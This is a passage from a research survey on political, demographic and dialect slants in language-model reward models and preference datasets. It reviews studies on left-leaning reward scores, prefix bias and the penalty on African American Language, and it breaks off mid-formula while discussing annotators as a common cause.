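Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly examines related questions in newer reward models. Christian and colleagues found differences in moral values between reward models built on different base models, and *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models with respondents to opinion surveys. Wang and colleagues' search of Skywork-V2-8B found no preference for a party on prompts about political figures, but it would have missed any lean that the judge model shares. It is uncertain whether a current reward model would still favour the left on most of Fulay and colleagues' topics.

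The amount of political text in the preference data is better documented. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used two language models to classify the texts in Olmo 3's DPO data. They found that 1.88% leaned left and 0.42% leaned right, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset released with UltraRM, also seems to contain little political text. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) searched it for texts about 32 US Supreme Court cases and found relevant ones for only 10.

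The 4.5 to 1 ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning texts doesn't explain why a reward model leans left. Preference training depends on which answer in a pair wins. If left-leaning texts outnumbered right-leaning ones among chosen and rejected answers alike, the reward model would be trained on more left-leaning text without learning to prefer it. To connect the data with the slant, researchers would have to compare how often each side wins when a left-leaning answer is paired with a right-leaning one. Such pairs must be rare because there are so few political texts, so a reward model's political scores probably depend heavily on what it generalizes from other comparisons.

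A separate experiment shows that a political preference in the reward carries over to the chat model. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) built a reward from 89 explicit criteria, which they derived from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. Liberal and conservative argument are separate criteria, so the reward can distinguish an answer that develops both sides from one that develops neither.

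Gaebler and colleagues raised the weight on conservative argument in a reward and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. They used the reward to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate answers to each training prompt, then trained chat models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI to imitate those answers. The experiment used 2,000 questions on 25 US political topics. All three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. By adjusting the weights, the researchers could produce a range of political leanings comparable to that of existing chat models. The experiment shows that a reward with a deliberate political lean can shift a chat model, but not that ordinary reward models have such a lean.

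### Whether a lean toward the evidence is a bias

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that researchers are wrong to treat the models' left lean as a fault.

1. Developers train chat models to be harmless and honest.
2. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are priorities of liberal morality. Developers don't train for loyalty, authority or sanctity, which matter more to conservatives.
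3. Honesty means following the best evidence, and denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right.
4. A model that meets these goals will therefore lean left, and removing the lean would make it less harmless or less honest.

Hagendorff supports the third step by citing Fulay and colleagues' reward models trained on facts, and suggests that these models lean left because the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate favours the liberal position. The results by topic don't fit this explanation well. The models' gap is only −0.07 on climate change, compared with −0.23 on labor unions, where most of the dispute is about values and interests. On the death penalty they lean right. The explanation is more plausible for the ordinary reward models, whose widest gap is on climate change, but their gap is almost as wide on animal rights, which no scientific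 consensus settles.

The second step is also overstated. When Gaebler and colleagues shifted their models' politics, the harmfulness of the answers changed little, though the two weren't entirely independent. This suggests that a chat model can be about as harmless with a conservative lean as with a liberal one. Many political disputes are also partly about what counts as harm. In the abortion debate, for example, people on both sides believe they are preventing it. And at least one developer trains for respect for tradition. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits that the company has rewarded in reinforcement learning since early 2024, including acknowledging the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

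Hagendorff's argument is sound for claims that evidence can settle, such as whether human activity has warmed the climate. Judging by the published examples, most of Fulay and colleagues' pairs are instead about what the law or the government should do.

### Chat models before and after preference training

Early evidence that the later stages of training move a model to the left came from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probabilities that each model gave to the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. For a question with N ordered options, the similarity is

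1 − W/(N − 1),

where W is the average number of steps by which one would have to move answers along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical. The table shows two OpenAI models, the pretrained davinci and the later text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF.

| Respondents | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
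| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The pretrained model was closest to moderates and about equally close to both ends of the spectrum. The later model was closest to liberals, but it had moved away from every group, including liberals, because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, if people are spread evenly over four options and a model always picks the first, W is 1.5 and the similarity is only 0.5. On a question about Joe Biden, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on approval, which is more uniform than any actual group of Democrats. Training with a weak KL penalty would have this effect, since it turns a modest preference into a near certainty.

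The shift wasn't universal. AI21's model trained on human feedback stayed close to the pretrained models, and text-davinci-003 sided with conservatives on religion. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's later models best matched groups that resembled the workers who had labelled data for InstructGPT, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because the data and workers behind the commercial models weren't public.

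Later comparisons disagree about where pretrained models start. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) asked models for U.S. policy recommendations and had GPT-4o mini rate them. Pretrained models' recommendations already leaned mostly left, and chat models' generally leaned further. Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, which partly addresses the objection that the evidence is too American. They phrased each statement 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each. Olmo 3's answers favored the same side of each policy issue at every stage of training, and preference training changed only how strongly. The pretrained version's answers were less consistent, as expected from a model not yet trained to follow instructions.

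Tam gave the pretrained and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to complete. The pretrained model's slant followed the wording of the prompt. It continued "Medicare for All would" with a prediction of disaster, and "Abortion access in America should be" with a claim that it is a right. The Instruct model gave a neutral description or arguments for both sides on every political prompt, apparently because Meta's training had taught it balance rather than a partisan slant.

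These findings are easier to reconcile if preference training rewards balanced answers most and left-leaning ones next. Polls and questionnaires don't allow balanced answers, so they would reveal the preference for left-leaning ones, while Tam's prompts let the model give a balanced answer. The policy recommendations fit this explanation less well, because a request for them doesn't force a model to take one side.

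### Slant in released chat models

Independent tests of released chat models still mostly find a left lean. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) used the Political Compass, a questionnaire of the type Tam criticizes, and rated every model it tested as economically left-wing and socially libertarian. *PoliticsBench* (2026) is less open to that criticism because it uses multi-stage role-play conversations. On a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), seven of eight models averaged between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that this wasn't significantly different from zero. No model moved by more than 8.5 points during the conversations.

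In Andrew Hall's study, the users who perceived a left-leaning slant in models' answers included both Republicans and Democrats, Stanford Graduate School of Business reports. When prompted to be neutral, many models could produce answers that more users trusted.

Developers' own tests give a more favourable picture, but they measure bias in chat models' answers rather than in reward models. In October 2025, OpenAI published results for about 500 prompts, which cover 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the bias in each answer from 0 to 1. Older models scored low (0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

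OpenAI's scores measure the size of a bias but not its direction, so a model that always favoured the left could get the same score as one that favoured each side half the time. The only evidence of direction is that charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative ones did. This could mean that the models lean left, or that they agree more readily with liberal users. OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence about the ones that do.

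Anthropic's test, from November 2025, pairs requests for the same task from opposing political sides, for example a persuasive essay for each party's health policy. A pair of answers is even-handed if the two match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Over 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. The grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested, though GPT-5 agreed with its verdicts on even-handedness 92% of the time. The Claude models were asked for balance in a system prompt, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the conditions weren't entirely equal.

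A chat model can score high on this test and still lean left in *PoliticsBench*, because it can write equally good essays for both parties on request but favour one when it has to choose. Under Anthropic's criteria, a difference in layout can also count as political bias. A model gets a low score if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. A reward model's general preference for lists wouldn't cause this difference, but a preference that varied with the side under discussion would.

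Rewarding only political balance would make a chat model vaguer, and reward models already rate vague answers more highly than readers do. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a judge model that places each answer on a scale from 1 (strongly left-wing) to 5 (strongly right-wing), using a left-wing and a right-wing answer as reference points. The judge also scores helpfulness from 0 to 2, because a chat model could otherwise earn full marks for balance with shallow answers that never reach a conclusion.

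## Demographic leanings and dialect

A slant can also follow region, income, sex or race, which the labels "left" and "right" describe poorly. *Reward Model Perspectives*, by Elle of the University of Oxford, compared seven open reward models with survey answers from different groups of people. The seven were UltraRM, Starling, Beaver, LLM-Blender and three from OpenAssistant, one built on DeBERTa and two on Pythia. All seven predate the Skywork-V2 series.

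### From reward scores to survey answers

Most of the results come from OpinionQA, the collection of Pew Research questions that Santurkar and colleagues put to language models. Elle used 493 of these questions, all with ordered options, and the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The reward model reads a question, its list of options and one option given as the answer, and scores it. Once every option has a score, a softmax turns the scores into an opinion distribution:

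P(option c) = exp(r(c)) / (sum of exp(r) over all the options).

The similarity between this distribution and a group's answers is 1 − W/(N − 1), averaged over the questions, which is the measure Santurkar and colleagues used.

One question is whether robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four options from "definitely happen" to "definitely not happen". Suppose a reward model scores the options 1.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which gives probabilities of about 28%, 46%, 17% and 10%, and a group of people chose them 10%, 35%, 35% and 20% of the time. W is the sum of the gaps between the running totals, 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.10 = 0.56, so the similarity is 1 − 0.56/3, or about 0.81.

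The result depends on the scale of the scores, even when the order of the options stays the same.

| Scores multiplied by | Opinion distribution | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26%, 27%, 24%, 23% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 28%, 46%, 17%, 10% | 0.81 |
| 4 | 12%, 86%, 2%, 0% | 0.75 |

Shrinking the scores improves the match because a nearly flat distribution is never very far from that of a divided group. In training, the softmax also gives the optimal chat model when β is 1 and the chat model starts out equally likely to choose each option.

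### Which groups the reward models match

Overall similarity to people varied mainly by reward model. On PRISM, a preference dataset that records who its annotators are, similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for the larger of the two Pythia models. (PRISM's options have no natural order, so these figures use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead.) Elle suggests that more capable reward models might match people better, but differences in score scale could produce a range like this without any difference in opinions.

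The ranking of groups by how closely the reward models matched them was more consistent. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between two reward models was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 and those who named neither main party nor "independent" also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with extreme political views ranked low. The rankings were most consistent for income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83). They were much less consistent for regions (0.45) and levels of education (0.42), so the match with less educated Southerners is one of the less certain findings. On PRISM, the correlations for single traits were lower, between 0.08 and 0.66.

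Elle is more worried by the reward models' shared ordering of the groups than by their differences in overall match, arguing that reward models with the same preference rankings produce the same chat model. That is true only if their scores are also equally spread out. Reward models can also rank the groups in the same order while preferring different answers.

Seven reward models with different base models and training data rank groups similarly. This may be due to a common cause, such as similar annotators, or to the measure itself. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) gave 43 language models 25 questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and the models tended to choose whichever option was labeled A. After the researchers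 averaged over different orders, the pretrained models' answers were almost uniform, and even the instruction-tuned models' answers were closer to uniform than to those of the American population.

A model with nearly uniform answers will appear closest to whichever groups are most evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern on the Pew polls too, where people with low incomes and political moderates gave some of the most evenly divided answers. Elle's reward models also matched people with low incomes well and people with extreme views badly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues didn't test reward models, but one could easily check the explanation with a hypothetical reward model that gives every option the same score. If it ranks the 60 groups in much the same order as the real models do, the order reflects how divided the groups are, and the real models' agreement is no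 evidence that they share a source.

### Why statement pairs and surveys can disagree

A reward model that best matches less educated Southerners seems hard to reconcile with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues found. The two studies share only one reward model, UltraRM-13B. Both also include a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, but Fulay and colleagues used the large version and Elle used the smaller base version. UltraRM is still an important case because it had the widest left lean of the three models that Fulay and colleagues tested.

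Both results can be true of the same scores. Suppose a survey asks whether the law should mandate paid family leave, and 90% of liberals and 40% of conservatives say yes. If a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no", it leans left on Fulay and colleagues' measure, because the left-leaning answer has the higher score. On the survey measure, the softmax gives "yes" a probability of 55%, so the similarity is 0.65 with liberals and 0.85 with conservatives. The reward model prefers the liberal answer, but so weakly that its 55% is closer to the conservatives' 40% than to the liberals' 90%.

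If a chat model starts out evenly split and β is 0.1, training with this reward model would lead it to say yes 88% of the time. Its similarity would then be 0.98 with liberals and 0.52 with conservatives. A weak left lean in the scores could therefore produce a chat model that resembles liberals, even if the survey measure placed the reward model nearer to conservatives. The difference in scores that Fulay and colleagues measured is more useful than the survey similarity for predicting the effect of training.

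The studies also asked about different subjects. Fulay and colleagues' statements are all partisan, whereas the Pew questions include subjects such as personal relationships and automation, on which left and right may hardly differ. Region and education are also not the same as ideology, since the South has many liberals. The formats differ too. A bare political statement can score higher because of its tone, while a survey option such as "a somewhat good thing" has little tone. Elle found that the ranking of options was robust to changes in the prompt's format, but checked this on only one question.

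A fairer comparison would use the survey questions for both measures. For each question, researchers could find the option that liberals choose more often than conservatives and check whether UltraRM scores it higher. If UltraRM usually does, the conflict comes from the measures. If it doesn't, the left lean may depend on how GPT-3.5 worded Fulay and colleagues' statements.

### Stereotypes and attempts to steer

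Elle also tested the reward models on two standard sets of stereotypes. In one item from BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the model is asked who probably planted the bomb. The short version doesn't give enough information to tell, while a longer version adds that the Christian confessed. UltraRM, Starling and LLM-Blender did well on BBQ. Beaver never chose the "can't tell" option. With that option removed, it was right about 50% of the time when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and about 40% when it went against it.

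StereoSet offers three continuations of a sentence. After "He is an Arab from the Middle East", the options are that he is a pacifist, that he is probably a terrorist, and, as an irrelevant option, that the dog wants a walk. UltraRM and LLM-Blender scored the stereotype highest more often than the alternatives. Beaver, DeBERTa and the smaller Pythia model showed little preference among the three, which isn't evidence of fairness because they also failed to reject the irrelevant option. A single label such as "left-leaning" is misleading for UltraRM, which leaned strongly left on policy statements and did well on BBQ but favoured stereotypes on StereoSet.

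If a reward model matches some groups badly, a developer might try telling it whose views to represent. Elle put a description of a person before each question, written as a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or a survey answer about the person's background. Santurkar and colleagues had used the same three methods on language models, most of which moved modestly toward the group described. The reward models hardly moved (the effect sizes were between 0.06 and 0.15), and most matched the group better without a description. This may be because preference training teaches a reward model to predict annotators' choices and doesn't require it to judge an answer from someone else's point of view. The descriptions didn't reliably reduce stereotyping either. With them, LLM-Blender significantly favoured stereotypes in 92% of tests, while DeBERTa significantly favoured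 the opposite in 72%.

### Adding "I am a woman" to an answer

Surveys and stereotype tests change what an answer claims about the world. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) instead put a short statement of identity, such as "I am a woman." or "I am black.", in front of an answer and left the rest unchanged. They trained their own reward models from seven base models and two sources of preference data. One source, the Stanford Human Preferences data, consists of pairs of Reddit comments labeled by number of upvotes. The other, from Anthropic, consists of answers written by a language model.

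The researchers gave a reward model the same answer with two different prefixes and counted how often each version won. Each should win half the time. They also added prefixes to a better and a worse answer and measured the change in the model's accuracy.

A reward model built on Llama 2 7B and trained on Reddit's legal advice forum preferred comments that began "I am a woman." to the same comments without a prefix 98.8% of the time, and to the same comments beginning "I am a man." about 90% of the time. It preferred "I am black." to "I am white." about 79% of the time. These figures show how often the model favored one version over another, so the change in accuracy is a better guide to the size of the effect. The model normally picked the better comment 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse comment cut its accuracy by 18 points, and adding "I am black." cut it by 15.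 On a forum about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the better comment began "I am a man." and the worse one "I am a woman."

The direction of the preference depended on the training data. Reward models trained on Reddit comments consistently preferred women to men. They also preferred black to Hispanic and Hispanic to white, though less consistently, and ranked comments with no prefix last. With Anthropic's data, answers without a prefix scored highest or tied for highest, women scored at least as high as men, and "I am white." usually scored higher than "I am black."

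Kumar and colleagues also asked the base models, before any preference training, which version of a response was better. The models' preferences differed. Flan-T5-Large, for example, strongly preferred "white" to "Hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. After training on the Reddit data, the models' preferences became similar, which is good evidence that preference data can determine a demographic slant. But none of the base models is newer than 2023, and a slant triggered by one short sentence may not behave like a slant on family leave.

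The result also doesn't show that Reddit's voters favour women. A comment that opens with a personal fact may suggest first-hand experience, which readers of an advice forum could well reward. That would explain why every prefix scored higher than no prefix. In Anthropic's data, a language model that announces its sex or race would look odd. A preference about the form of an answer could therefore explain part of both patterns, though not why female prefixes scored higher than male ones.

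Kumar and colleagues tried to remove the effect by adding three copies of each training pair with randomly chosen prefixes and the original label. The prefixes then appeared equally often on winning and losing answers, so the reward model learned to give them less weight. After this training, the prefixes changed accuracy far less, and accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly fell. Training with racial prefixes also somewhat reduced the effect of gender prefixes, and vice versa.

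### African American Language

Dialect can reveal a speaker's group even when the speaker doesn't state it. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also known as African American English. They automatically translated the prompts and answers of 1,843 non-programming items from RewardBench into the dialect. Ten translation rules change the grammar, such as by dropping "is", and ten more change the spelling to reflect pronunciation. In an earlier validation of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

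All 17 reward models were less accurate on the items translated into African American Language. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. One reward model correctly preferred a refusal when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but preferred the answer "1234" when the prompt was translated to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Mire and colleagues found little African American Language in the preference datasets, so the lower accuracy may come from poor comprehension of the dialect rather than a preference against it.

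They then measured preference directly by scoring the same text in both dialects. The table gives the range of effect sizes, which are average differences in score divided by the spread of those differences. A positive number means the reward model favoured standard English.

| Comparison | Models significantly favouring standard English | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Translated answers | 17 of 17 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
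| Translated answers, prompt in African American Language | 17 of 17 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Texts written by people | 6 of 17 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The middle row shows that all 17 reward models favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American Language. This rules out one innocent explanation, that the models simply score answers higher for matching the style of the prompt. A chat model trained on these scores would learn to answer in standard English however the user writes.

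The last row covers 2,365 pairs of texts, each made up of a text in African American Language, usually a tweet, and a standard English version written by a person. On these pairs, nine of the reward models significantly favoured African American Language, and two showed no significant preference. Many of the effects in both directions were very small.

### Would a preference for formal prose be enough?

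A penalty on African American Language is a slant as well as a preference about form, but it could arise without any preference about the group itself. A reward model that only preferred edited, conventionally spelled prose would give lower scores to typing errors, slang and African American Language alike. Speakers of the dialect would be penalized more because more of their ordinary writing departs from the standard.

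The difference between the translated and the human-written texts fits this account. Changing spelling by rule can make text look full of errors, and Wang and colleagues found that at least one leading reward model, Skywork-V2-8B, penalizes typos. The standard version of a tweet is presumably still informal, so a preference for formal prose would affect the scores less. A reward model that penalized the dialect itself should have done so in tweets too, and most of the 17 didn't. But the tweets are weaker evidence because they had no prompts and were unlike anything in ordinary preference data, so Mire and colleagues rely mainly on the translated texts.

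There is also reason to suspect that bias against speakers of African American Language enters somewhere in the process. Mire and colleagues cite earlier work in which tweets in the dialect were more likely to be labeled "offensive". If annotators of preference data react the same way, a reward model could learn to penalize the dialect more than other informal writing.

An experiment could test whether a preference for standard prose fully explains the lower reward scores for African American Language. Researchers would compare it with other departures from standard English, such as random typos, internet slang, or Appalachian English, a regional dialect that many white Americans speak, and match them for how much of the text changes. The preference would be enough to explain the gap if all of them lowered reward scores by about the same amount, but not if African American Language lowered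 them more. Mire and colleagues compared only two dialects, so the preference for formal prose is plausible as a partial cause but unproven as the whole one.

If a preference for formal prose fully explains the penalty on dialect, the penalty would be the clearest case of a stylistic preference and a slant with a common source, because the two would be the same preference. It would lend little support to the shared-source claim in other cases. A preference for formal prose can't explain why a reward model favours a statement supporting mandatory family leave over an equally formal one opposing it.

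Kumar and colleagues' remedy might work whatever the cause. A developer could translate randomly chosen answers in the training pairs and keep the labels, to teach the reward model that dialect doesn't decide which answer is better. Speakers of the dialect may not want that, though. Mire and colleagues mention a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used African American Language as less trustworthy, and less suited to its role, than one that used standard English. Many may prefer answers in standard English, but that doesn't justify a reward model judging answers less accurately when the user writes in African American Language.

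## Annotators as a common cause

If annotators tend to find African American Language offensive, a single label can pass on both a preference about form and a judgment about a group. The annotator reading of the shared-source claim extends this to tics and slants in general. Whoever labels preference pairs has tastes in form and views on values, both affect which answer they choose, and the reward model learns both from the same choices. For an annotator i who compares answers A and B,

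P(i picks A) = σ(q + sᵢ · f + vᵢ · o).

Here q is how much better A is in ways that every annotator values. The difference in form, f, is 1 if only A is a list, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they match. The difference in position, o, is defined the same way for a view such as support for mandatory paid family leave. Annotator i's liking for lists is sᵢ, and their support for the mandate is vᵢ. The dataset records only which answer won.

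For annotators to be the common cause, both s and v have to differ from zero on average over the pool.

### Two preferences in one label

Suppose a company hires all its annotators from one group, whose members like lists and support the mandate. The annotators pick the list 70% of the time when two answers take the same position, and the answer that supports the mandate 70% of the time when both have the same layout. Each preference then corresponds to a difference of about 0.85 in Bradley-Terry score.

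Now suppose every pair in the dataset compares a list that supports the mandate with a plain paragraph that opposes it. The two effects add up to 1.69, so the annotators choose the list 84% of the time. Three very different reward models would predict that rate equally well.

| Bonus for a list | Bonus for supporting the mandate | List wins on exercise advice | Support wins at equal layout |
|---|---|---|---|
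| 0.85 | 0.85 | 70% | 70% |
| 1.69 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| 0 | 1.69 | 50% | 84% |

Only the reward model in the first row matches the annotators' preferences. The second rewards lists more strongly than the annotators do and has no political slant. The third has a stronger political slant than the annotators and no preference for lists. These labels are equally consistent with all three, so which one results depends on the starting network and the details of training.

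Adding pairs in which the list opposes the mandate and the paragraph supports it solves the problem, because the annotators would split evenly on those pairs and only the first reward model predicts that. A varied dataset can therefore separate form from values, even though a single label mixes them.

The makeup of the annotator pool can still link a stylistic tic to a political slant. Suppose one group picks lists over prose 70% of the time and supports the mandate 70% of the time, while a second group has the opposite preferences at the same rates. If each group supplies half the labels, lists and support for the mandate both win 50% of otherwise equal pairs, and the reward model learns neither preference. If the first group supplies 80% of the labels, both win 62%. The company may have hired more people from that group for reasons unrelated to either preference, such as price, but the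 reward model would still learn both.

### What preference datasets reward

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets to find which features of an answer are associated with being preferred. They did not choose the features in advance, and they removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

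1. They turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's.
2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-describes each difference using a few features from a short list. Here the list had 32 features, about four of them active in any one pair.
3. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words. Another checked the description on 300 further pairs, and the researchers dropped descriptions that didn't hold up.
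4. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, with the difference in length held constant.

The table gives some of the results as percentage-point changes in win rate. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's data for training a helpful and harmless assistant. In Community Alignment, people chose among four answers that one model had written to express diverse values.

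| Dataset | A feature of form | A feature of content or values |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | headings, lists and bold: +19 | refusing the request: −31 |
| Community Alignment | prose instead of a list: −48 | traditional, cautious choices that respect authority: +17 |
| HH-RLHF | neutral, non-profane tone: +14 | helping with a violent or illegal request: −14 |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone: +9 | definitive opinions in place of neutrality: −8 |

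So annotators' choices are associated with features of both kinds, as the premise requires. The features also have some connection to the reasons annotators gave. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of those explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random. One annotator wrote that the list format made a cycling route easier to read.

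Movva and colleagues don't claim that each of these correlations is causal, but they point out that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it caused the choice. *Preference learning in shades of gray*, a 2026 analysis of human preference data, found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answer people chose.

Annotators can express a preference only where the two answers differ, which limits how much their politics can matter. In Arena's data, the two answers differed in formatting in 45% of pairs. In the DPO data for Olmo 3, only about 2% of texts leaned left or right. Annotators who felt equally strongly about lists and family leave would therefore provide far more evidence of their preferences about lists.

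How the answers were produced matters as much as who judged them. PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to start conversations about values. But PRISM's answers, sampled from 21 language models, differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they raised social justice or the environment. One dataset could therefore reveal preferences that the other couldn't, regardless of the annotators' views.

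### Where datasets disagree

Formatting and directness were consistently preferred across the datasets. Most other preferences were specific to one dataset, and some reversed. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, which PRISM's annotators disliked more than any other feature in the comparison. On Reddit, answers that took a critical stance did better, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred optimistic ones. HH-RLHF's annotators rewarded deflecting unethical requests, while Arena's voters penalised refusals more than anything else.

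This is hard to reconcile with any account in which annotators share one set of tastes. Developers often mix several datasets, and opposite preferences may then partly cancel. The preferences most likely to survive are those that nearly every pool shares, which in this analysis concern directness and layout. That would help explain why tics such as lists are so common across chat models. It does less to explain the left lean, which is also common, because no political preference was similarly widespread across the datasets.

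Preference labels can also give a misleading picture of annotators' values. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost heavily (−34 points), although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. They were probably rejecting irrelevant answers rather than environmentalism. In one example, someone who asked for stylish outfits for a formal event got a lecture on renting and thrift shops. In another, a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to consider the environmental impact of an online presence.

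Movva and colleagues warn developers that a reward model trained on these labels might learn to penalize sustainability itself, even on questions where it is relevant. If it did, the model would have a value slant that came from the labels but that few annotators shared.

### Who the annotators are

Public preference datasets draw on different groups of people. According to the survey *Bridging the Gap* (2023), Anthropic collected HH-RLHF through Upwork and MTurk, two online marketplaces for freelance and piecework. Arena's labels come from its users, and the Reddit data's labels come from upvotes. PRISM records its annotators' countries but not their politics, while Community Alignment records both, along with age, gender and education. Much less is known about the people who label data for commercial chat models.

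Because Community Alignment identifies its annotators, Movva and colleagues could estimate the effect of each feature for each person. Annotators differed most over prose versus lists. The average effect of prose was −0.37 on the regression's scale, where a negative value means that annotators preferred lists, and the standard deviation between annotators was 0.42. The next most divisive features had a standard deviation of 0.22. The model implies that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists. The same calculation implies that about 10% favour sustainability, which had an average effect of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22.

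They also tested whether groups of annotators differed. The table shows some of the features for which they found significant differences, after correcting for the number of tests.

| Annotators grouped by | Features of form | Features of content or values |
|---|---|---|
| Age | prose or lists | none |
| Gender | prose or lists | well-being and relaxation |
| Education | prose or lists | cultural or spiritual reflections |
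| Country | prose or an outline, for drafted text | sustainability; traditional choices |
| Politics | none | sustainability; cultural or spiritual reflections |

The paper gives significance levels but not the direction of each difference. The last row is still relevant to the shared-source claim because annotators with different politics differed on values but not detectably in how much they liked lists. Replacing left-leaning annotators with right-leaning ones might therefore shift a reward model's values without changing its layout preferences, but hiring from another country could change both, as in the example with two groups.

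### Whether different labels produce different models

Movva and colleagues also changed labels directly. They took the 1,000 Arena pairs that most clearly favored an unsafe answer over a refusal, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model from Llama 3.2 3B on the result. Its accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, while its other abilities hardly changed. Because the starting network was the same in both cases, the result shows that labels alone can reverse a reward model's preference about what an assistant should agree to do. This fits with Kumar and colleagues' finding that their reward models' preferences about race and sex became more alike after training on the same Reddit data.

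Two Stanford researchers tested the effect of replacing one group of annotators with another, which neither of the experiments above did. Their small study used PRISM ratings from the United States, Britain, Chile and Mexico. They kept only conversations that weren't steered toward values or controversy, so the data had little or no political content. For each country, they used DPO to train a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on about 600 pairs of answers, one rated high and the other low. They wanted to know whether each model would pick up its raters' style and, with it, their opinions.

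The style carried over slightly, if at all. In 290 answers to 30 neutral prompts, the American model used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British one used more question marks. These were the only reliable differences among 22 features, and chance alone would produce about one such difference. A classifier given all 22 features correctly identified which model had written an answer only 52.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

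The models didn't detectably pick up the opinions of their raters' countries. The researchers compared each model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in the four countries. If opinions had carried over, a model trained on a country's ratings should match that country better than the other three. The American and British models did, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries worse, by 0.033 and 0.016. The intervals for all four differences included zero. Every model was closest to American and British opinion, regardless of who had rated its training data, which suggests that these opinions came from Qwen.

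The result counts against a strong version of the premise, in which a group's choices between ordinary answers also pass its politics to the model. The experiment excluded political answers, so it provides little evidence about the more direct route, in which annotators choose between them. The researchers call the result preliminary. Six hundred pairs may be too few to change even a model of this size, and the Chilean and Mexican comparisons used only 200 to 500 survey questions, against about 1,000 for the other two countries.

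### A liking for familiar text

Annotators might also have a single general taste that affects both form and values. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a liking for typical text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. To represent this, Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

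r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

The true usefulness of the answer is r_true, π_ref is the pretrained model, whose probabilities serve as a measure of how typical a text is, and ε is noise. If α is positive, annotators favour the more typical of two equally useful answers. Putting this reward into the formula for the best chat model gives

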